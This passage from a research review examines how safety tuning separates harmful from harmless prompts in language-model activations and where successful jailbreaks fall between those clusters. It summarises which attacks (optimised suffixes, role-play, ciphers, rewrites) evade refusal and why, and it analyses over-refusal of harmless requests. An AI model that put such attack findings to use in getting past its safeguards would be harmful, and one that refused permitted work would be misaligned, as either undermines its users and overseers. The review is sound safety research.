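|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, base | 2–23%, depending on the layer |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 23–53% at layers 10–14, 18% at the last layer |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 99% at layer 18 |
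| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | at least 98% from layer 12, reaching 100% |
| Weighted word counts | 27% |

The base models' scores are low, but shuffling the harm labels reduced them to almost nothing, so they are not an artifact of region size. Rumbelow found that the base models had grouped some harmful prompts by topic.

The contrast between 23% and 99% still exaggerates the change. A single harmless prompt disqualifies a whole region, so large regions rarely qualify. Base Gemma had only 49 regions at layer 13, averaging about 48 prompts each, while tuned Gemma had 162 at its best layer, averaging about 15. If each prompt in a mostly harmful region had a 5% chance of being harmless, a region of 48 prompts would be entirely harmful about 9% of the time and a region of 15 about 46% of the time, even though harmful and harmless prompts would be equally mixed in both.

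Rumbelow's appendix compares layers with similar numbers of regions, which removes most of this effect.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 23% (49 regions, layer 13) | 54% (57 regions, layer 8) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% (59 regions, layer 13) | 87% (65 regions, layer 10) |

In both families, the tuned models score about 2.3 times as high as the base models. The base models therefore reach a little under half of the tuned score, compared with four-fifths on the probe measure. The word-count baseline used 161 clusters, so its 27% can be fairly compared with the tuned models' scores but not with the score for base Gemma, which has 49 regions.

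### How both results can hold

Word counts show the same contrast without a language model. A classifier trained on them separates AdvBench from Alpaca almost perfectly, at 0.992. Yet when Rumbelow clustered prompts by their word counts, with AdvBench among the five harmful sources, only 27% of the harmful prompts ended up in wholly harmful clusters. The classifier uses labels to learn which few words distinguish the groups, while clustering has no labels and so uses all the words, most of which concern the subject of the request.

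The same thing can happen with activations. Suppose that prompts differ only in topic and in harm, along perpendicular directions. Let $T$ be the distance between two topics and $D$ the distance between a safe and a harmful prompt on the same topic. The squared distance between any two prompts is then

$$d^2 = T^2\,[\text{topics differ}] + D^2\,[\text{harm differs}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Say that $T = 5$ and $D = 3$ in the base model. A harmful question about chemicals lies 3 from a harmless question about chemicals, but 5 from a harmful question about fraud. If clustering joins prompts less than 4 apart, it sorts them by topic, and every cluster contains both safe and harmful prompts.

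Now suppose tuning raises $D$ to 8 and leaves $T$ unchanged. The harmful chemicals question is now closer to the harmful fraud question than to the harmless chemicals question. With a threshold of 6, clustering groups the prompts by harm, and the share of harmful prompts in wholly harmful clusters rises from zero to 100%. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.5 along the harm direction, the groups are 6 standard deviations apart before tuning and 16 after, so a probe's AUROC rounds to 1 both times.

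Rumbelow similarly says that, at coarse resolution, a region contains activations that share their most heavily weighted feature. The jump after instruction tuning therefore suggests that something related to harm has become the most heavily weighted feature, not that tuning created it. Tuning could also have shrunk the differences between topics. The method scales every activation to length 1, so it can't distinguish a larger $D$ from a smaller $T$.

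That feature could have been refusal, since Rumbelow reads activations at the final token of the chat format. But among the harmful prompts that the tuned models answered, 32 of 34 in Gemma and 75 of 78 in Llama still fell in regions containing only harmful prompts. This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that answered harmful prompts lie nearer the harmless ones at the end of the template. The results are compatible if the answered prompts form small, separate regions on the harmless side. Rumbelow's score would count those prompts as harmful, but comparing their distances to the two groups' averages would not.

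Verma and Bharadwaj (2025), in *The Hidden Space of Safety*, measured more directly how much the distinction dominates the activations. They passed 5,000 English sentences, half of them toxic, through Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the same pair in which Jain and colleagues found clusters only after tuning. In the plane of the final layer's first two principal components, the difference between toxic and non-toxic sentences accounted for 0.81% of the variance in the base model and 61.20% in the chat model. If these are shares of the total variance in the plane, $D/R$ rose from about 0.18 to 2.5.

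Despite the 0.81% share, the base model may still distinguish toxic text, since a probe could use a distinction outside this plane.

Verma and Bharadwaj attribute the change to preference tuning and say the reference model has already had supervised tuning. But the checkpoints they list are base models, so the rise includes the effects of every training stage between the base and chat versions. Their inputs are also toxic sentences rather than harmful requests, and a model may process an insult differently from a request for help with a crime.

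### A new direction or an old one stretched

Tuning could widen the base model's gap between safe and unsafe prompts in the same direction, or separate them in a different one. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the Llama-3.1-8B base model, a version with supervised tuning only, and Meta's fully tuned Instruct version. For each model, they subtracted the average activation for 128 Alpaca prompts from the average for 128 AdvBench prompts. They call the result a refusal direction, though it is only the difference between the two averages.

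The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity to the directions in both tuned models. By comparison, a direction that separates true statements from false ones barely changed. A truth probe trained on the base model classified statements in the tuned models about as accurately as the tuned models' own probes did, with differences of less than 4 percentage points.

They then added each refusal direction to the activations for harmless prompts and measured how often the model refused.

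| Direction added | Refusals in the supervised model | Refusals in the Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% |
| From the base model | 85% | 8% |
| From the supervised model | 100% | 98% |
| From the Instruct model | not tested | 100% |

Du and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction transfers poorly from base to tuned models. This is clear for the Instruct model but less clear for the supervised one, where the base model's direction caused refusals 85% of the time. Before any tuning, the base model also refused 21% of harmful prompts without intervention.

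The low similarity between the directions may partly come from the method. For each model, Du and colleagues chose the layer and token position where the direction worked best. If those choices differed between models, that alone could make the directions differ. Wording probably contributes too. The base model's direction may mostly reflect vocabulary and sentence form, while a tuned model's direction also reflects the response the model is about to give.

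The supervised model in this comparison comes from the Tulu 3 project, not from an earlier stage of Meta's Instruct model. The two share only their base model, yet the direction from one caused the other model to refuse 98% of the time. So supervised tuning alone seems enough to produce a direction that a fully tuned model also uses.

### Which stage does the work

The OLMo models are better suited to this question because their developers release a checkpoint after each stage of training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) estimates refusal vectors in OLMo checkpoints from the base model through supervised tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. A working refusal direction is present after supervised tuning. Removing it affects refusals much more from DPO onwards, but the direction hardly changes, and the vector's length at each layer stays about the same.

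The length is the most relevant result here because a refusal vector is usually the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activations, which makes its length the centroid distance $D$. If this vector was computed that way, DPO did little to push the centroids apart in these models, although it changed how much their refusals depended on that direction. The gap could still have widened relative to the spread if the activations within each group moved closer together. According to the study, the checkpoints also differ in data and training history as well as in objective, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one stage.

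Different starting points may explain why this result seems to conflict with the experiments in which DPO clearly widened the gap. Haldar and colleagues applied DPO directly to base models, and Jain and colleagues used it as an alternative to supervised safety tuning. In OLMo, DPO comes after supervised tuning that has already taught the model to refuse, so there may have been less separation left for DPO to add.

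Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found a larger role for preference tuning in OLMo-3-7B, but they measured a different kind of separation. They tested whether the weights a model needs for writing harmful answers are distinct from those it needs for everything else. For each weight, they estimated how much harder a harmful answer would be to produce if that weight were zero. They set aside the weights that also matter for harmless tasks and removed the most important of the rest, between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all parameters in their main experiments. The weights are separable if removing them sharply reduces harmful output and leaves general ability intact.

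After pretraining and after supervised tuning, most of the apparent separability in OLMo-3 collapsed when Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal. From DPO onwards, removing the weights reduced harmful output even in a model that could no longer refuse, which suggests that preference tuning changes more than a model's willingness to answer. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction tuning but no explicit alignment training, showed no such separability once refusal was disabled. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that without a controlled experiment they can't fully distinguish the effect of alignment from the effect of more training.

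These results don't measure the distance between safe and harmful prompts. A model could place the two groups far apart and still use the same weights to produce harmful and harmless answers. The models could still recognise harmful requests after losing the weights for answering them, so recognising these requests is at least partly independent of answering them.

Some Qwen base models already refuse certain requests, which Orgad and colleagues take as a sign that the models were partly aligned before release. This complicates every comparison that starts from a base model. Haldar and colleagues used Qwen2.5 base models, so some of the 4.5 standard deviations of separation they found before preference tuning may come from alignment data in pretraining rather than from ordinary text.

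Pretraining can also affect what preference tuning does later. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six versions of a model that differ in the last stretch of pretraining. After supervised tuning, the versions scored within a few points of each other on refusal, general ability and instruction following. After the same DPO procedure, their refusal rates diverged, and the safety-focused version refused harmful requests most consistently. These are measurements of behaviour, but they make it doubtful that researchers can divide the gap neatly between training stages, because a difference that appears only after DPO may have been present since pretraining.

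### The same tuning in different languages

Another way to separate the effects of pretraining and tuning is to compare languages within one model, since preference data are mostly in English. If tuning produces most of the gap, it should widen the gap mainly in English.

Verma and Bharadwaj found that preference tuning Llama-2-7B raised the share of variance due to toxicity by 60.4 percentage points for English, but by only 26.9 for German, 20.0 for Hindi and 10.1 for Chinese. The amount of text available in each language doesn't fully explain this order, since Chinese is far more common than Hindi on the web.

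Two components captured only about half of the variance, so a wider comparison used ten components and the Bhattacharyya distance in six pairs of base and tuned models. Between the base and tuned models, the distance rose in every pair for English, but for Hindi it rose in some pairs and fell in others. A harder test used toxic sentences and detoxified versions that often differed by only one or two words. In Llama-2, the English sentences remained separated, but the Hindi ones showed no clear separation in either the base or the chat model.

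The gap may be weak in a language because pretraining did not teach the model enough of that language to recognise harm, or because tuning did not connect recognising harm to refusal. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* attributes unsafe answers in languages with little training data to poor separation of harmful and harmless prompts.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) disagree in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They tested three instruction-tuned models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten widely used languages, but only 43.9% in six with little online text, such as Yoruba and Khmer. Yet a harm direction computed from the ten widely used languages separated harmful from harmless prompts in the others, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most.

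Aziz and colleagues argue that the model refuses fewer harmful prompts in the less common languages because those prompts score lower along this direction. They still score above the harmless prompts, but fewer of them reach the level at which the model refuses. When the researchers added more of the direction to the activations, the model refused many of the harmful prompts it had not refused before. This agrees with *Refusal Direction is Universal* (2025), which reports that a refusal direction from one safety-aligned language also works in others.

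However, *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) points out that the harmless prompts in this dataset are clearly harmless, so surface cues could inflate the AUROC. When the harmless prompts more closely resembled harmful ones, the AUROC fell by less than 0.04 in widely used languages but by 0.20 to 0.42 in languages with little data. The larger fall would reduce an AUROC of 0.85 to between 0.43 and 0.65, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

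Other studies also find a limit in the representation itself. In *Minionese* (2026), separation is high and stable across layers for well-resourced languages but falls towards chance for the least-resourced ones, and later layers don't recover it. In most of that study's failures, however, the model represented the harm but the refusal signal was too weak. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that harmful prompts in its target languages connect only weakly to the activations that harmful English prompts produce.

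Tuning most plausibly enlarges a distinction that the model must first learn in pretraining. In English, the base model already represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and tuning makes it dominant. In a language the model barely knows, tuning would have little to enlarge. The evidence for this last claim is indirect, because among the studies covered here only Verma and Bharadwaj compared languages before and after tuning, and their three non-English languages all have a fair amount of text online. Running the hard-negative test in a language such as Yoruba, on base and tuned versions of the same model, would show whether the base model had a distinction for tuning to enlarge.

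## Where do adversarial prompts land between the two clusters?

The clusters described so far consist of requests in ordinary wording, and the activations of a jailbreak prompt may not resemble those of ordinary harmful prompts. In most models studied, successful attacks lie closer to the safe prompts than plain harmful requests do. But attacks shift a prompt's activations in different ways, and some succeed even though a probe still classifies the request as harmful.

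### Attacks on the small model

Jain and colleagues built all three classes of attack into their artificial language. For competing objectives, they used inputs that combined a safe operator with an unsafe one, and inputs that mixed safe-dominant with unsafe-dominant operands. For unfamiliar formats, they used operators that were absent from the safety data but had the same meaning as operators in it. For optimised inputs, they appended learned vectors to an unsafe input, and using more vectors made the attack stronger.

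Against the version tuned with DPO at the higher learning rate, attacks using mixed operators succeeded 31.5% of the time, those using mixed operands 97.2%, and those using unfamiliar operators 96.1%. Jain and colleagues then repeated the τ measurement, replacing the plain unsafe inputs with only the successful attacks. The gap from the safe inputs shrank, especially for the attacks that nearly always succeeded, and it shrank further as the optimised attacks included more vectors. K-means, which had separated plain safe and unsafe inputs well in the later layers, separated safe inputs from attacked ones poorly.

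τ also approaches zero when an input moves perpendicular to the line between the centroids, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that the attacked inputs lie among the safe ones. Suppose the safe centroid is at (3, 0) and the unsafe one at (−3, 0). An input at (−3, 0) has a τ of −6. If an attack moves it to (−3, 20), its τ rises to −0.88, even though it is more than three times as far from the safe centroid as before. Jain and colleagues don't say whether they kept the original unsafe centroid or recomputed it from the attacks. If they recomputed it, the gap measures how far the attacks lie from the safe inputs but not where they lie relative to plain unsafe ones.

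Part of the shrinkage must come from the text of the answers, which also affects τ. The effect of the weight change ΔW is cleaner evidence, because Jain and colleagues measured it before the model wrote anything. Unlike plain unsafe inputs, successful attacks produce little response from ΔW, and mixed operands produce essentially the same response as safe inputs.

The choice of inputs makes this result less surprising. An attack that triggered ΔW strongly would probably have ended in a refusal, and so would not have been in the sample. The mixed inputs are also partly safe by construction, so one would expect them to lie between the two clusters. A better test would compare successful attacks with failed attacks of the same kind.

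### Failed and successful attacks in chat models

Lin and colleagues made this comparison in real chat models. They started from 100 plain harmful requests and applied three attacks. Two of these use the model's internals to optimise the text, one by adding a suffix and the other by revising the whole prompt. In the third, another language model rewrites the request.

They fitted PCA to the 200 matched "How to" questions and projected every prompt's hidden state, taken from the last token at the final layer, onto the first two components. They then measured each group's average position along the line between the harmful and harmless centroids. In Llama-2-7B, for example, the plain requests lay 5.5 units from the harmful centroid and 85.0 from the harmless one, about 6% of the way from harmful to harmless.

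The table converts all their distances this way, so 0% is the harmful centroid and 100% is the harmless one. In each pair, the first number is for failed attacks and the second is for successful ones.

| Model | Plain requests | Optimised suffix | Optimised revision | Rewrite by another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6% | 20%, 50% | 17%, 49% | 59%, 68% |
| Llama-2-13B | 1% | 17%, 53% | 35%, 51% | 55%, 59% |
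| Llama-3-8B | 28% | 45%, 48% | 41%, 53% | 61%, 64% |
| Gemma-7B | 10% | 49%, 52% | 23%, 45% | 57%, 55% |
| Vicuna-7B | 58% | −14%, 8% | none failed, 47% | 54%, 50% |

In all three Llama models, successful attacks moved farther towards the harmless centroid than failed ones. The same was true in Gemma except for rewrites by another model, where failed attacks moved farther. Lin and colleagues attribute this exception to Gemma's lack of explicit safety alignment, but the difference is only two points and may be chance. Some of the groups are also very small, as the optimised revision succeeded only once in Llama-3-8B and several of the Llama-2 averages come from five or six successes.

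Stopping each optimised attack as soon as it worked also exaggerated the difference, because failed attacks kept running. When Lin and colleagues let every attack run to the end, the difference for the optimised suffix in Llama-2-7B fell from 30 points to 15. In Gemma it reversed by about one point.

A prompt's position on this line doesn't determine whether the attack succeeds. In every model, the failed prompts rewritten by another model lay closer to the harmless centroid than the successful optimised prompts did. One likely reason is that rewriting can remove the harmful request. The resulting prompt is harmless, so it lies closer to the harmless centroid, and Lin and colleagues count an off-topic answer as a failed attack.

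Vicuna fits the pattern worst, though Lin and colleagues report its positions only in the appendix. Its plain harmful requests lay slightly nearer the harmless centroid, yet it answered only about 4% of such requests. The optimised suffix worked on 99 of the 100 requests, but it moved them back towards the harmful centroid, to an average of 8% of the way from the harmful centroid to the harmless one. Either Vicuna doesn't use this direction to decide whether to refuse, or the "How to" questions don't capture the direction it does use.

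To test whether movement along the line helps an attack, Lin and colleagues optimised attacks for that movement. The success rate of the optimised suffix rose from 41% to 69% in Llama-2-7B, from 26% to 62% in Llama-2-13B, and from 62% to 81% in Gemma, even though Gemma separates the two kinds of prompt poorly. The success rate of the optimised revision rose by at most seven points in the Llama models and fell from 60% to 46% in Gemma, a drop they attribute to the method's erratic search.

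Moving a prompt towards the harmless centroid can make an attack more effective but doesn't guarantee that it succeeds. In Llama-2-7B, the suffixes that still failed under the new goal had moved their prompts 64% of the way there on average, farther than the 50% for suffixes that succeeded under the old goal.

### Asking the model to judge the request

A model that answers a jailbreak prompt may still be able to recognise that it is harmful. In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) asked chat models to judge jailbreak prompts and also to respond to them. Qwen2.5-7B identified 84% of 500 prompts from one attack as harmful, but resisted only 8% when it had to respond. Llama-3.1-8B identified every prompt from another attack as harmful, but resisted 34%.

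One study examined the last token's hidden state at the final layer for 100 benign requests, 100 plain harmful requests and 100 jailbreak prompts from four attacks. In two-dimensional PCA plots for Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, a straight line separated the benign requests from the plain harmful ones, and the attacks shifted requests towards the benign side. Adding an instruction to judge the request's safety moved the jailbreak prompts back towards the harmful side.

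The words of the original harmful request also affected the output more when the model had to judge the prompt instead of following it. Ding and colleagues deleted one token at a time to find the 15 that affected the output most. When the model was judging, the overlap between these tokens and the original request rose from 0.16 to 0.33 in Gemma and Qwen, and from 0.21 to 0.30 in Llama.

The return to the harmful side is weaker evidence than it looks, because the added instruction is about safety and could shift any prompt, as safety prompts did in the study by Zheng and colleagues. Ding and colleagues describe the shift only for jailbreak prompts, so it isn't clear how much of it depends on the request being harmful. The behavioural result is less affected by this problem, because the models still answered most ordinary questions about as well as before under the full defence, which has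 them judge a request before responding.

These results suggest that an attack can succeed even when the model's activations still encode that the request is harmful, because that information has little influence on the answer. A prompt's position therefore depends on the task as well as the request, and the same harmful content can lie on either side of the boundary.

### More than one route

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested whether the most successful attacks lower the harm signal in a model's activations the most, as they should if every attack worked by making a request look harmless. They used 25 types of attack and 352 harmful requests in four chat models. They estimated a harm direction from harmful questions and harmless rewrites of them, then measured how closely each prompt's activation at the end-of-instruction marker aligned with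 that direction.

Most of the effective attacks lowered the alignment, but the size of the drop did not correspond to how often an attack succeeded. Attacks that placed the request among harmless writing tasks lowered it the most, yet one of these worked only 33% of the time on Vicuna-13B. A role-play attack on Qwen1.5-14B succeeded 97% of the time with a comparatively small drop. On MPT-7B, the drops were small overall, but several attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time.

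Even the drops that Ball and colleagues found may not reflect a loss of perceived harm. They read the activation at a template marker, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations follow refusal more closely than harmfulness. When Ball and colleagues averaged over all the prompt's tokens instead, the drops became smaller in every model except MPT. They suggest that an attack could work without hiding the harm, either because the model detects the harm but fails to trigger a refusal or because the goal of following instructions overrides the refusal. *HARC* offers the related hypothesis that some attacks suppress the refusal direction whether or not the harm signal is present. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers.

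Probes at every layer also suggest that attacks work in several ways. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained probes on harmful requests and lightly edited safe versions, then applied them to prompts from seven attacks. In Llama-2-7B, the probes were nearly 99% accurate on ordinary prompts from about layer 10 onward. They classified requests embedded in a fictional scenario or a different task as safe at every layer. They classified other attacks, including prompts rewritten by another model, as safe in early layers but harmful by the final layers.

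For one of these rewrites, refusal words remained the most likely continuation from the middle layers to the last. Such an attack can still work, because a model may begin with a refusal and then go on to give a harmful answer. An activation read just before the answer can't show this later change.

The results for rewrites by another model seem to conflict with those of Lin and colleagues, who placed successful rewrites 68% of the way to the harmless centroid in the same Llama model. The two studies used different individual prompts and different reference sets. Lin and colleagues drew their line between two groups of "How to" questions, while He and colleagues trained their probes on commands and edited versions of them. The same attack can fall on either side of the boundary depending on which reference prompts were used to set it.

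Attacks also spread out in directions that have little to do with harm. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, plotted seven families of jailbreak prompts for Llama-3.1-8B in three dimensions. The families occupied different regions, and some overlapped with benign prompts, including ones that only sound dangerous. This is a problem for a score that places every prompt between two centroids. But Dang and colleagues say the plots alone can't be used to tell whether the families share a safety direction in the full space. The spread may mostly reflect form, since a role-play, a cipher and a foreign-language prompt look very different even when they contain the same request.

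There is some evidence of a shared component. Ball and colleagues computed a vector for each type of attack by subtracting the activation for the plain request from the activation for the attacked one. Plots of these differences formed clusters by type, yet the average vectors for different types mostly had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose each vector consists of a common part $s$ and a part $u$ specific to its type, with all these parts perpendicular and each $u$ equally long. The cosine similarity between two types is then

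$$\frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2+\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

so a value of 0.5 means that the common part accounts for half of the squared length. Separate clusters and a shared direction can therefore exist together.

The common part affects behaviour. When Ball and colleagues subtracted the vector for one attack type while the model processed successful attacks of various types, the average success rate dropped from 100% to at most 14%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 57% to 71%. The common part could represent perceived harm, but it could also represent a weaker tendency to refuse or the presence of extra text around the request.

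Defences that rely on one precomputed direction have had mixed results. In tests by Dang and colleagues, a steering method called InferAligner raised the share of foreign-language attacks that Llama-3.1-8B resisted from 22% to 82%, but the model still resisted none of the attacks written in ciphers. Another steering method, AdaSteer, raised resistance to the cipher attacks to 82%, so InferAligner's failure may come from its particular vector and not from steering in general. The InferAligner results still show that a direction can work against one class of attack and fail against another.

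### Why the average gap misses searched-for prompts

The separation gap is an equally weighted average over a fixed list of prompts, but an attacker can try many versions of one request and needs only one to succeed. If one in 1,000 harmful prompts moved from a typical harmful position to a typical safe one while the centroids stayed fixed, the gap would shrink by about 0.1%. That change is too small to notice, even though an attacker might find one of the prompts that moved.

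The number of attempts can matter as much as the gap. If each version of a request independently has a chance $p$ of getting past the refusal, the chance that at least one of $n$ versions does is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Haldar and colleagues' results imply separations of 4.5 standard deviations for Qwen2.5-7B before DPO and 6.8 after it. If the model refuses everything on the harmful side of the midpoint, and new versions of a request scatter like ordinary harmful prompts, then $p$ is 1.2% before DPO and 0.03% after it. With 100 attempts, DPO lowers the attacker's chance of success from 71% to 3%. With 10,000 attempts, the chance is 97% even after DPO.

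In this idealised case, the wider gap helps much more against a short search than a long one, where it helps very little. Real attacks fit these assumptions poorly. Optimised attacks use each attempt to improve the next, so they need far fewer attempts than random sampling. Attacks in unfamiliar formats may move a prompt into a region with no ordinary prompts, where the spread of ordinary prompts can't be used to estimate $p$.

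A wider gap between the clusters might not make attacks harder. If tuning doubled all distances along the line between the centroids, the same change of wording would move a prompt twice as far, so an attack that had moved a prompt halfway across would still move it halfway. The attack would become harder only if the distance between the centroids grew by a larger factor than the distance the attack moves a prompt, or if the model began to refuse prompts closer to the safe cluster.

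A more relevant measurement would be the safest-looking position that an attack with a fixed budget reaches for each harmful request. In the Llama models, this would capture part of what makes attacks succeed. In Vicuna, it could have missed the optimised suffixes, which almost always succeeded even though the prompts containing them stayed close to the harmful centroid.

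## Does a wider gap make a model harder to attack?

Across tuned versions of the same model, a wider gap between safe and harmful prompts usually goes with fewer successful attacks. The best figures come from one research group and one 7-billion-parameter model, and they include large exceptions. It is much less clear that the gap itself protects the model, because training that widens it also changes other things, such as how readily the model refuses.

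### Twenty-two versions of one model

In the first version of their paper on divergence estimation, from February 2025, Haldar and colleagues described their distance measure as a statistically significant indicator of resilience to jailbreak attacks. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, they call it an indicator of "model safety". Statistical significance means only that a correlation this strong would be unlikely if the distance and resilience were unrelated. It doesn't show how well the distance predicts attack success.

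The 2026 experiments are more useful here because they provide both numbers for every tuned model. Haldar and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-7B in 22 ways and attacked each version with two sets of prompts. The first set consists of harmful requests with an added suffix. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) finds the suffix by using a model's gradients to search for text that prevents a refusal. The second set is SALAD, a broad benchmark of harmful requests. Four of the 22 versions show the general pattern.

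| Training | Bhattacharyya distance | GCG success | SALAD success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.77 | 37.2% | 78.9% |
| KTO | 5.99 | 21.3% | 68.4% |
| BCO | 8.53 | 14.3% | 45.0% |
| FDO, reverse KL | 14.34 | 1.2% | 8.8% |

BCO's distance is about 50% larger than DPO's, and its attack success is 23 percentage points lower on GCG and 34 points lower on SALAD. Across all 22 versions, the correlation between distance and attack success is −0.78 for GCG and −0.75 for SALAD. In a linear fit to the SALAD results, attack success falls by about 4 percentage points per unit of distance, but the predictions are typically off by about 16 points. Distance can therefore distinguish a very weak model from a very strong one, but it is a poor guide to which of two similar models is safer.

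The correlation also appears when the versions are split by training data, so it doesn't come only from a contrast between good and bad data. Among the 15 versions that learned at least partly from compliance–refusal data, it is −0.84 for both attacks. Among the seven that learned only from scores for their own answers, it is −0.67 for GCG and −0.63 for SALAD, although seven is too few for a firm conclusion.

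The paper also gives each model an average robustness score, but this should not serve as further evidence because a quarter of the score is the distance itself, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. The model with the widest gap gets 25 of its 81 points this way. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rest of the score has a correlation of about 0.85 with distance across the nine direct losses. However, the KL version of FDO, with a distance of 13.02, does no better on the remaining measures than KTO, with a distance of 4.48.

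The two groups also overlap far too little to explain how often attacks succeed. If the groups were Gaussian clusters of the same shape, BCO's distance of 8.53 would put fewer than one in 50,000 harmful prompts on the safe side of the midpoint. Yet 45% of the SALAD requests succeeded. Either those requests lie somewhere other than the harmful prompts used to measure the distance, or the model answers many requests that fall on the harmful side. The second does happen in other models. In Rumbelow's experiment, tuned Llama answered 78 harmful prompts, 75 of which lay in regions with no harmless prompts.

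### Equal distances, unequal resistance

Haldar and colleagues produced 18 of the 22 versions by pairing each of six divergences with each of three sources of training answers: a fixed set, the model's own answers, or both. Each cell below gives the distance, followed by attack success on SALAD.

| Divergence | Fixed answers | Both | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson χ² | 17.33; 16.2% | 12.48; 14.7% | 6.31; 17.0% |
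| Reverse KL | 14.34; 8.8% | 16.65; 4.8% | 5.37; 35.5% |
| Total variation | 13.46; 39.0% | 18.04; 30.0% | 4.02; 87.6% |
| Hellinger | 10.89; 38.7% | 9.74; 38.2% | 6.44; 70.4% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 9.14; 54.0% | 12.13; 48.8% | 4.47; 58.1% |
| KL | 8.29; 56.5% | 10.52; 52.5% | 4.20; 77.9% |

With the χ² loss, the distance varies almost threefold, but attack success stays between 14.7% and 17.0%. In the last column, the Hellinger and χ² versions have nearly the same distance, yet SALAD requests succeed four times as often against the Hellinger version. GCG attacks succeed 30.2% of the time against the Hellinger version and 1.5% against the χ² version. SALAD requests also succeed much more often against the model with the largest distance, 18.04, than against the reverse KL model with a distance of 16.65.

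Averaged across the three columns, the χ² and total variation losses produce almost equal distances, 12.0 and 11.8, but attacks on SALAD succeed on average 16% of the time with χ² and 52% with total variation. The choice of loss evidently affects resistance in some way that the distance doesn't measure.

This makes the loss a likely confounder. A loss that keeps changing the model after others have flattened out may both move prompts further apart and make refusals more certain. Distance and resistance would then rise together even if neither affected the other. The 2025 paper *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* concludes from an analysis of gradients that DPO's loss is not well suited to learning refusals. If so, weak refusal training may explain both DPO's narrow gap and the high success rate of attacks against it.

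Comparing the first two columns within each row holds the divergence fixed. Adding the model's own answers to the training lowered SALAD success in all six rows. The drop was 4.0 to 9.0 points in the four rows where the distance grew, but only 0.5 and 1.5 points in the two where it shrank. This is better evidence of a link between distance and SALAD success than the overall correlation, although it rests on six pairs and a single figure for each model.

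The BCO result suggests how much these figures can vary for incidental reasons. BCO uses the same loss as the Jensen–Shannon version of FDO, except that it shifts the reward. Its distance is slightly smaller (8.53 against 9.14), but its attack success on SALAD is 9 points lower, a difference as large as the biggest improvement in the row-by-row comparison.

### Models that refuse too much

A model can also resist more attacks by refusing more prompts, even if the gap between safe and harmful prompts stays the same. Suppose that the two groups lie 3 standard deviations apart along some direction, each follows a normal curve, and the model refuses everything on the harmful side of a threshold. With the threshold at the midpoint, the model answers 6.7% of harmful prompts and refuses 6.7% of safe ones. Moving the threshold one standard deviation towards the safe group cuts the share of harmful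 prompts answered to 0.6% but raises the share of safe prompts refused to 31%.

Attack success rates are therefore comparable only between models that refuse similar shares of harmless requests. Haldar and colleagues measured usefulness with exam questions, a test of following instructions and a set of reasoning problems. A model that refused nearly everything would score badly on these, but they are not designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. A model could do well on all three and still refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

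The usefulness scores give no evidence that general unhelpfulness explains the exceptions. No GCG attack succeeded against the χ² model trained on fixed answers, yet it scored 55.3% on following instructions, about the same as DPO's 54.8%. The χ² model trained on its own answers scored only 43.5%. But the total variation model also trained on its own answers scored 42.3% and complied with 87.6% of the SALAD requests, so a low instruction-following score doesn't imply frequent refusals.

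Over-refusal could either weaken or strengthen the correlation. A model that gives the same refusal to every prompt may bring the two groups together at the final token, so it would have a narrow gap despite low attack success. If a model refuses only requests that sound dangerous, its attack success would also be low, but its gap would be wide as long as the safe prompts used to measure it are plainly harmless. This second model would look ideal in the table even though it would refuse legitimate questions about poisons or explosives.

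Activations at the final token partly reflect the decision to refuse, so some of the correlation may also arise because both quantities measure refusal, one in the activations and the other in the model's answers.

### One gap, three kinds of attack

The small model that Jain and colleagues trained on an artificial language largely avoids over-refusal, because all six safety-tuned versions still followed at least 98.6% of safe instructions. Jain and colleagues tested each version with 1,000 examples of each kind of jailbreak and scored an attack by the share of output tokens that correctly carried out the instruction.

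| Safety tuning | Learning rate | Mixed operators | Mixed operands | Unfamiliar operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 10⁻⁴ | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Unlearning | 10⁻⁴ | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| DPO | 10⁻⁴ | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Supervised | 10⁻⁵ | 92.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Unlearning | 10⁻⁵ | 51.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| DPO | 10⁻⁵ | 56.1% | 93.5% | 93.6% |

Models tuned with DPO or unlearning had wider gaps than those tuned with supervised tuning, and they resisted attacks that combine a safe operator with an unsafe one much better. At the higher learning rate, DPO cut the success rate of these attacks to 31.5%, compared with 88.1% for supervised tuning. The other two kinds of attack still succeeded more than 96% of the time, so the wider gap made almost no practical difference against them.

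Jain and colleagues cite these results to support their claim that attacks are harder to create against DPO and unlearning. The claim is true in every column, but the advantage is at most 8 points in the last two, and an attacker who can choose the method would not use mixed operators.

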